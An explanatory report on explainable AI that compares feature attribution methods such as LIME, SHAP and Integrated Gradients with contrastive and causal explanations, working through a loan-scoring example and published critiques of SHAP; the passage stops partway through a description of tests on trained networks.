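# Feature attribution compared with causal and contrastive explanations of AI models

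## What kinds of answer can explain a model's prediction?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. This report compares three kinds of explanation for a single prediction. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced this output rather than another. A causal explanation identifies what caused the output and what would have changed it. These explanations answer different questions, and a correct answer to one can mislead someone who was asking another.

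A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. Its inputs are features, such as a person's income, and its output for one set of inputs is a prediction, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity depends on who is looking, since a doctor may not understand a network that makes sense to its developers. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs on the finished model to account for one of its predictions.

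In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three reasons why someone subject to an automated decision might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better one next time. The law has also moved towards requiring explanations, though unevenly. Wachter and colleagues argue that the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 contains no legally binding right to an explanation, while Afroogh and colleagues describe it as establishing one. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *FADO* that the later AI Act's article on explanation covers individual decisions by high-risk systems.

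### One refused loan, three questions

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, where both amounts are in thousands:

score = income + 5 × savings

The bank approves any application that scores 75 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 4, so the score is 40 + 20 = 60 and the bank refuses the application. The average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 5, which gives 50 + 25 = 75. Across all applicants, savings equal one tenth of income.

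This model is a useful example because it is fully transparent, so anyone can check an explanation of it by arithmetic. With a real black box, the explainer can usually only feed in inputs and observe the outputs.

The applicant might first ask which features mattered, and by how much. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as the question that feature attribution answers, and they note that every answer needs a reference point. If the reference is the average applicant, our applicant falls 15 points short. Income is 10 below average and counts once, so it accounts for −10. Savings are 1 below average and count five times, so they account for −5. Together they account for the whole gap, which is easy to divide because the model only adds its inputs together. When features interact, there is no obvious division, and many tools use Shapley values, a rule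 from game theory for dividing a joint result.

The applicant now knows that income did twice as much damage as savings. But what would it have taken to get the loan?

That question is contrastive because it asks why the bank refused rather than approved. The output that occurred, the refusal, is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind, the approval, is called the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports as a main finding that people ask for explanations in this form even when they don't state the foil. Which details are worth mentioning depends on the foil. In an example from Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an image classifier correctly labels a picture of a crow. An attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most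 of these don't help somebody who wants to know why the label was not "magpie", since magpies have beaks and feathers too. The helpful answer is that a magpie has white colouring.

In the loan example, the fact and the foil differ by 15 points. Savings of 7 instead of 4 would have made up the difference, and so would an income of 55 instead of 40. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual more generally as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that denies a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000.

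Income had a larger attribution score than savings, −10 against −5, but changing the decision would take a smaller increase in savings (3 thousand) than in income (15 thousand). These results are consistent because the attribution depends on each feature's weight in the formula and the applicant's distance from the average, while the size of the change needed depends only on the weight and the distance to the threshold. If the applicant asked why the bank had also refused a smaller loan with a threshold of 65 points, savings of 5 thousand would be enough to change that decision, but the attribution would stay the same.

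Both answers so far treat the features as if each could change independently of the others. Wachter and colleagues make this part of their definition, which holds all other variables constant. But people's finances seldom work like that, since someone who gets a raise usually saves part of it. So the applicant could ask a third question, about what caused this refusal and what would happen if their income really went up.

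Answering that takes a claim about what causes what. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, borrows a working definition from the philosophy of science: one thing is a cause of another if changing the first would change the second, or at least change how likely its various values are. The usual tool for making such claims precise is a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others and on outside factors. For the loan it could be this:

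- income = whatever the applicant's job and other outside factors make it
- savings = income ÷ 10
- score = income + 5 × savings
- decision = approve if the score is at least 75, otherwise refuse

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. Setting income to 50 raises savings to 5, so the score becomes 75 and the bank approves. A raise of 10 thousand is enough, whereas the counterfactual that held savings fixed required 15 thousand. The causal explanation of the past decision also differs from the attribution. Savings were low because income was low, so the whole shortfall of 15 points is due to income, 10 directly and 5 through savings.

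| | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 | 5 | 75 | approve |
| The applicant | 40 | 4 | 60 | refuse |
| Savings changed alone | 40 | 7 | 75 | approve |
| Income changed alone | 55 | 4 | 75 | approve |
| Income set to 50, savings held still | 50 | 4 | 70 | refuse |
| Income set to 50, savings follow | 50 | 5 | 75 | approve |

Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If the bank learns that a stranger has savings of 7, it can infer an income of 70. But if somebody gives our applicant 3 thousand, savings rise to 7 and income stays at 40, because in the equations savings depend on income and not the other way round. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer so that it reads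 zero doesn't change the pressure.

The causal explanation depends on its equations being right, and the equation for savings is an assumption. In the records, savings equal one tenth of income, but the same pattern would appear if family wealth determined both and neither affected the other. In that case, a raise to 50 would leave savings at 4 and the score at 70, and an applicant who had relied on the causal explanation would be refused again. The attribution and the simple counterfactual avoid this mistake because they do not depend on how savings arise, but they also cannot be used to predict what a raise would do.

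### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Causal explanation" can mean an account of either what made the model give its output or what causes the real-world outcome that the model predicts, which for the bank is repayment. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same features appear in both.

Suppose that repayment depends on income alone. The bank's model can still rely on savings, because savings track income perfectly in the records. The statement "savings of 4 rather than 7 led to the refusal" is then true of the model, which approves the applicant with savings of 7, but false as an explanation of who repays. If the applicant borrows 3 thousand from a brother and keeps it in the account for a week, the score rises to 75, but the applicant is no more likely to repay the bank and may well be less likely to, because of the new debt.

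In general, a variable that does not cause the target can still affect the model's prediction, as *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) points out. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the model's prediction but will not change whether they are infected. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a lending example, in which people open dummy credit card accounts. This can raise their credit scores without making them better able to repay.

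The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Flaxman and colleagues drew five small causal diagrams, generated data from them, and compared each highlighted feature's importance to a fitted predictor with its effect on the outcome. In one diagram, a feature caused by the outcome was important to the predictor, although changing it would not affect the outcome. In another, one feature affected the outcome only through a second. The predictor had access to the second feature, so it made little use of the first. Changing the first would still have had a large effect on the outcome, but someone relying on importance to choose what to change would have overlooked it.

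By default, explainable AI explains the model and not the world, which Afroogh and colleagues count among its failings. Users should be warned about this, because words like "reason" and "factor" invite people to hear a claim about reality. But it is not always a flaw in the methods, since sometimes a person needs to know about the model itself. König and colleagues separate two purposes. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, however foolish the model's grounds are. Wachter and colleagues give the example of believing that a person is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn, and an applicant whom a model had marked down for their star sign would want to know. Someone who wants recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision, also needs to know about the world, or the advice may amount to gaming the model.

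Some answers fall in between, such as the answer that a raise of 10 thousand would have secured the loan. It uses a real-world relation between income and savings, but its equations don't include repayment. It therefore explains the bank's decision but doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan.

### Faithful and stable explanations

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing. Our applicant might accept that the bank refused because of an unsteady job history, but that explanation would be unfaithful because the formula contains nothing about jobs. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would duplicate the model, which would then no longer be a black box. They are right about completeness, but a partial explanation can be exactly faithful within its limits.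 For example, a single run of the model can confirm the statement "with savings of 7 the bank would have approved".

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the explainer or retrains the model. Reruns matter because many explainers sample altered inputs at random, so two runs can give different numbers for the same refusal. Retraining matters most for advice. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the weight on savings drops from 5 to 4, with the threshold still at 75. The applicant who has saved up to 7 now scores 40 + 28 = 68 and is refused again. Shmueli and colleagues use "stability" more narrowly, for a counterfactual that still holds after the model changes. Avasarala and colleagues point out that explanations can themselves lead to such changes. If enough people follow advice that only helps them game the score, the score predicts less well, the lender retrains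 the model, and the old advice stops working.

Neither property guarantees the other. A program that printed "income too low" after every refusal would give stable explanations, but they could be wrong for an applicant with a high income and no savings.

### When the input is a sequence of steps

So far the input has been two numbers with no order between them. Many organisations also keep records of what happened and when, and they train models on those. Imagine that the bank handles each application in five steps: it receives the application, checks the credit record, requests a payslip, verifies the income, and issues a decision. In the terms that Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, set out, one run of this process, such as our applicant's, is a case. Each step that takes place in a case is an event. The ordered list of events in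 the case is its trace:

⟨receive application, check credit, request payslip, verify income, refuse⟩

An event log is a collection of traces from many cases. The same trace can occur more than once, since many applications go through identical steps. Events may also include details such as a timestamp or the clerk's name. Yaacov and colleagues worked with real logs that yielded datasets of up to 130,000 traces, and single traces of up to 1,800 events.

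Predictive process monitoring predicts the outcome or next steps of a running case from the steps recorded so far. The bank trains a model on finished cases and their outcomes. When a new case reaches the payslip request, the model predicts whether it will end in a refusal.

All three questions also apply to that prediction: how much each step contributed to it, why the model predicted refusal rather than approval, and which steps caused the prediction. But an explainer can alter the input less freely. In the loan formula, an income of 55 with savings of 4 was unusual but possible. In a trace, if the bank verifies income from the payslip, deleting "request payslip" but keeping "verify income" creates a case that the process could never have produced.

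## How does feature attribution work, and why do most tools use it?

For models more complex than the bank's formula, an attribution method needs a general procedure for dividing the output among the features. Three of the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each runs the model on altered versions of the input and turns the results into one number per feature. They differ in which altered inputs they use and how they combine the results.

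### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME fits a small linear model that imitates the black box in that neighbourhood, and the weights of the linear model serve as the explanation. The steps are:

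1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each of which is either present or absent. For a text the parts are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing random selections of parts. In an image, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
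5. Pick a limited number of parts, such as ten, and fit a linear model to them by least squares, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

For the loan, we can treat a feature as absent by replacing it with the population average, which gives four versions of the application. The original scores 60, the version without income scores 70, the version without savings scores 65, and the version without either scores 75. A linear model that starts at 75, subtracts 10 if income is present and subtracts 5 if savings are present reproduces all four scores, so LIME's weights are −10 and −5. The closeness weights make no difference here because the fit has no errors. With a curved model they would matter, and a different σ could change LIME's weights.

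Ribeiro and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their own method. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on a property of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. A model can also be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear model approximates it well. The user can at least detect this second problem by checking how closely the linear model matches the black box on the altered copies.

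### SHAP

SHAP applies the Shapley rule to a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players in a game and the model's output as what they earn together. The rule also requires knowing what each smaller group of players would have earned alone. A value function gives this amount as the model's average output when only that group's features are known.

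Imagine revealing the features one at a time. Each feature changes the average output when its turn comes, but the size of the change can depend on which features came before it. The Shapley value of a feature is its change averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one. The value function is v, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the average output when feature i is added to S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

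For the loan, we need four values of v. When a feature is unknown, we average over its values in the whole population, regardless of the values of the known features.

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 + 5 × 5 = 75 |
| Income | 40 + 5 × 5 = 65 |
| Savings | 50 + 5 × 4 = 70 |
| Income and savings | 40 + 5 × 4 = 60 |

If income comes first, it changes the average from 75 to 65 (−10), and savings then change it from 65 to 60 (−5). If savings come first, they change it from 75 to 70 (−5), and income then changes it from 70 to 60 (−10). Both orders agree, so the average changes are −10 for income and −5 for savings, which sum to 60 − 75 = −15. For any linear model with features averaged in this way, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut multiplies the feature's weight by its distance from its average. The first attribution of the loan used this shortcut.

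Averaging features independently is a simplification. In the bank's records, savings are always one tenth of income, but the calculation uses an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5, who matches no one in those records. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with averages that account for such relations, then offer independence as an optional assumption that makes the averages easier to compute. Other value functions can give different attributions for the same prediction.

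The formula is also expensive. With 30 features there are over a billion sets to evaluate, so practical tools estimate the result. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, uses LIME's regression with different weights. For an altered copy in which k of the n features are present, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a copy with one feature present gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five gets about 0.0014. The copies with all features or none get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the prediction and the average output exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights returns the Shapley values, whereas LIME's own weights in general do not.

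### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly. The gradient at a single point can be zero even for a feature that affects the output. For example, a model might have a single input x and an output that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that measures importance by that gradient alone would give x no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

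Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. In general, the baseline of an attribution method is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which the method measures contributions. For SHAP on the loan it was the whole population of applicants, and here it is a single input. The attribution for feature i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

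In this formula, f is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values for feature i. The number α, from 0 to 1, marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The expression in square brackets is the gradient for feature i at that position, and the integral averages it over the line. Multiplying by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) turns this average rate of change into an amount of change in the model's output.

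In the capped model, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes as enough to come within 5% of the exact integral.

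In the loan example, the gradients are 1 for income and 5 for savings at every input. With the average applicant as the baseline, the attributions are again −10 and −5. With an applicant who has no income and no savings as the baseline, they are +40 and +20. The model and the application are the same, but both features now count in the applicant's favour because the baseline applicant would score 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. There isn't always an obvious candidate, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice an open research question.

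### What the methods guarantee

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have mathematical guarantees, including completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In the loan example, the attributions of −10 and −5 sum to −15, which is the model's output of 60 for the applicant minus its output of 75 for the baseline. LIME does not guarantee completeness. Completeness is most useful when people act on the model's numerical output, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums.

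Another is linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Suppose the bank averages its score with a second score that gives 2 points per thousand of income and ignores savings. The attributions for the second score are −20 and 0, so those for the averaged score are −15 and −2.5. Linearity helps with models such as random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, because one can explain each tree separately and average the attributions.

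Axioms like these can single out one method. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gives four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods.

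Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are each provably unique, but within different classes of methods, so they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between those points, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. A Shapley calculation gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the output until the other has been raised too. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

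The guarantee for SHAP also depends on a fixed value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) stress in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that Shapley values are unique only for a chosen function, and that each choice produces its own set of values. I would therefore not take "unique" to mean "correct". The axioms determine how to divide the output, but not how to treat a feature whose value is unknown.

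### Why attribution became the default

Attribution requires little from the user. A causal explanation of the loan needed an equation for how savings depend on income, and a contrastive one needed a foil. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the input, a way to fill in missing features, and the ability to run the model. The same code therefore works on any type of model, including random forests and neural networks. Integrated Gradients is less general because it needs gradients, which decision trees do not provide.

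The baseline partly serves as a foil, since an attribution measured from the average applicant explains why a particular applicant scored below average. Software can fill in a baseline automatically, which is convenient but means that a user may not notice the comparison.

Feature attribution also always gives one number for each feature or part, so a developer can draw the same bar chart for every prediction and average the numbers over many predictions to summarise the model. Counterfactuals are less uniform. The loan had at least two, savings of 7 or an income of 55. Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* that the number of combinations to search can grow very quickly when features are categories instead of numbers.

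Speed also helped, though it varies with the method and the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes. Shapley values are slow to compute for images. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following one order of the features takes 10,000 runs of the network. Versions for particular kinds of model are faster. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network layer by layer, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

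Finally, the methods were easy to start using. Lundberg and Lee published code with their paper, so anyone with a trained model could try SHAP without implementing the mathematics. Integrated Gradients hardly needs its own package, because it leaves the network unchanged and only calls a standard gradient function repeatedly.

Specialists describe feature attribution as the norm, though they are giving informed judgements rather than measurements of its use. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey called it one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them. In April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues, who consider SHAP's scores flawed, still called it the best-known attribution tool and described its use as ubiquitous.

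In process monitoring, a review that Mehdiyev and colleagues released in December 2023 covers 67 studies of explainable or interpretable process prediction, 40 of which used black-box models. Counting the studies it names under each method gives 17 that used Shapley values and 8 that used LIME. Five used both, so 20 studies used at least one of the two. Only 5 used counterfactual explanations, and 2 of those also used Shapley values. Four times as many studies used attribution as used counterfactuals, but this is a single research field, and the count reflects what researchers publish more than what companies use.

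The popularity of feature attribution in predictive process monitoring also owes little to testing. *Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, October 2025), an expanded review, covers 107 articles, of which only 18 formally evaluated their explanations by quantitative or qualitative methods. The review attributes the appeal of Shapley values to their basis in game theory and to the ease of combining individual attributions into a picture of the whole model, but neither shows that the explanations are faithful.

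### What attribution does well

Attribution works very well on additive models. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave −10 and −5 for the loan when they measured from the average, and both numbers are easy to interpret. For example, replacing the applicant's income with the average would raise the score by exactly 10, whatever the savings are.

Tests on other models provide some evidence of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features an explanation should find. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This tested whether LIME could identify the right features in small, transparent models, which is easier than accurately measuring each feature's contribution in a large one.

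Attribution perhaps has its best record in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained after a clean-up of such words reached 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the original test, so someone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

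The researchers then showed LIME's explanations of both classifiers to people recruited online without machine learning expertise, and most of them chose the better classifier. A simpler procedure, which removed the most influential words until the prediction changed, also helped people choose correctly, though less often. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In a further experiment, other non-experts marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, taking about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

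In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so part of the change may have come from being asked again, but the rise from 12 to 25 is large for such a small group.

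In each of these cases, the model relied on something a person could immediately recognise as irrelevant. The students knew that snow does not make a dog a wolf, so the explanation only had to highlight the snow. They did not need to know how much the snow had contributed or what the classifier would have done without it.

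## What do attribution scores fail to show about a model's behaviour?

Attribution scores, even when computed exactly, show less about a model's behaviour than users often assume. A feature with a score of zero may still affect the prediction, increasing a feature with a positive score may not increase the output, and a larger score may not mean that the model relies on the feature more.

### A score of zero for the feature that matters

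Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. While x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ doesn't affect the output, but changing x₁ to 0 raises it to 3/2. An explanation of this prediction should therefore identify x₁ as the important feature.

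SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features. With all four inputs equally likely, the averages are:

| Known features | Inputs in the average | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (3/2 + 1) / 2 = 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1 (+1/4), and x₂ then leaves it at 1 (0). If x₂ comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4 (+1/2), and x₁ then lowers it to 1 (−1/4). Each feature's SHAP score is the average of its two changes, which is 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. The scores sum to 1 − 3/4, as completeness requires, but they attribute all of it to x₂, the wrong feature.

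The mistake comes from the average of 5/4. When x₁ is unknown, the value function includes inputs where x₁ is 0, and on those inputs x₂ has a large effect. SHAP attributes that effect to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 1. The same average makes x₁ appear to lower the output in one of the two orders, which cancels the increase in the other.

The error can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces −1/2 with 1 − 6α and 3/2 with 1 + 2α, so that x₁ always scores 0 and x₂ scores α. It also constructs smooth models with the same defect, including Lipschitz-continuous ones, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

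The exact zero depends on the assumptions that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. If x₂ were 1 for 80% of the population, x₁ would score −0.15 and x₂ would score 0.1. But x₂ would still get credit for an effect it does not have at this input.

SHAP scores can be defended as correct by their own definition. They divide the gap between this output and the average output, and somebody who doesn't know x₁ learns something about the output from x₂. The scores also satisfy the Shapley axioms, which require a zero only for a feature that never changes the average, whatever else is known, and x₂ changes it in one case. I think this defence is right, but the score still does not describe what would happen if x₂ changed. Users have some reason to expect that it does. Marques-Silva (2026), in the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*,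 quotes a 2010 paper on Shapley explanations that promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction.

The talk also reports how often such failures occur among all 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. It calls a feature irrelevant if the feature belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, and in 11.90%, a relevant feature scores zero.

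These percentages make failures look more common than they are, because a function counts as failing if any one of its 16 inputs fails. Across all 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, the talk lists 105,184 cases in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in 1,664 cases, or about 0.16%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike anything that training on real data would produce. Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The counterexamples justify checking those conclusions, but they don't show how many would change.

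### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues present a replacement tool, nuSHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A set of features has value 1 if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, while x₂ = 1 does not. Whichever feature is revealed first, the value rises from 0 to 1 when x₁ becomes known, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Under this rule, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

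However, these scores no longer measure how much a feature changes the output, or in which direction. In the loan example, neither an income of 40 nor savings of 4 guarantees a refusal, since a high enough value of the other would secure approval. Only the two together guarantee it, so each scores 0.5. They would still score 0.5 each if the bank's weight on savings were 4 or 6 instead of 5. If the output is a number rather than a class, the user also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

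Guarantees are hard to check for complex models, so nuSHAP only searches for counterexamples in a sample of inputs, such as the training data. If few of those inputs share the applicant's values, a set of features can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample. Speed is less of a problem, since nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average on images of handwritten digits and SHAP took 281, although SHAP was faster on several small tables. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

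Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average similarity was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.41 on spam emails and 0.00 on the digit images. They summarise the results as "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits but not the irises. The comparison also cannot establish which tool is better, because a low similarity counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts nuSHAP's definition of importance.

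### Why the sign of a score can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general result that covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete.

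The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little and the others stayed fixed. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near the applicant's current income, or that it falls. Let "rising" be the null hypothesis, which the user keeps unless the attribution gives a reason to reject it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps "rising" when the score does rise. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the score falls. Each is measured on the model for which the user's rule works worst. The theorem states that

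specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit. So no way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof needs two more assumptions. The baseline must include at least one value outside the range the user is asking about, such as a training example with a much lower income. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in either way near the input and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

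A version of the loan example shows how the proof works. Suppose networks A and B both score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 0 for an income of 0 and 60 for an income of 40,000. Between incomes of 38,000 and 42,000, A's score rises by one point per thousand, while B's falls at the same rate. With an income of 0 as the baseline, completeness requires both networks to have an income attribution of 60 − 0 = 60 for an applicant earning 40,000.

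Let r be the probability that the user rejects "rising" after seeing an attribution of 60. Because of network A, specificity is at most 1 − r, and because of network B, sensitivity is at most r, which gives the theorem's inequality. The attribution could also have been any other number. For example, if both networks gave 50 for an income of 0, the attribution would drop to 10, but nothing would change for applicants with incomes near 40. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

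This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for all models in a rich class, but an attribution could still be informative about the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case in a very simple class, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They found that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope there at least a quarter of the time.

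For example, let a = 1 and n = 2. At x = 1, the slope is 1, so the output rises with x, but the output itself is 0. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the average output over the baseline is 0.6, so the attribution is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the conditions for this result too broadly. They require only that xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline. The bound holds if x also averages 0, which is common because people often centre their data. With a single baseline at x = 0.8 and n = 2, however, the sign would be wrong for only about 2% of these models. The attribution indicates the slope more reliably with this closer baseline, which supports their view that much of the problem comes from the model's behaviour far from the input.

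### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them.

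They used these answers for two tasks. In the recourse task, the attribution had to show whether increasing or decreasing a feature would give the higher output on average. In the spurious-feature task, it had to show whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

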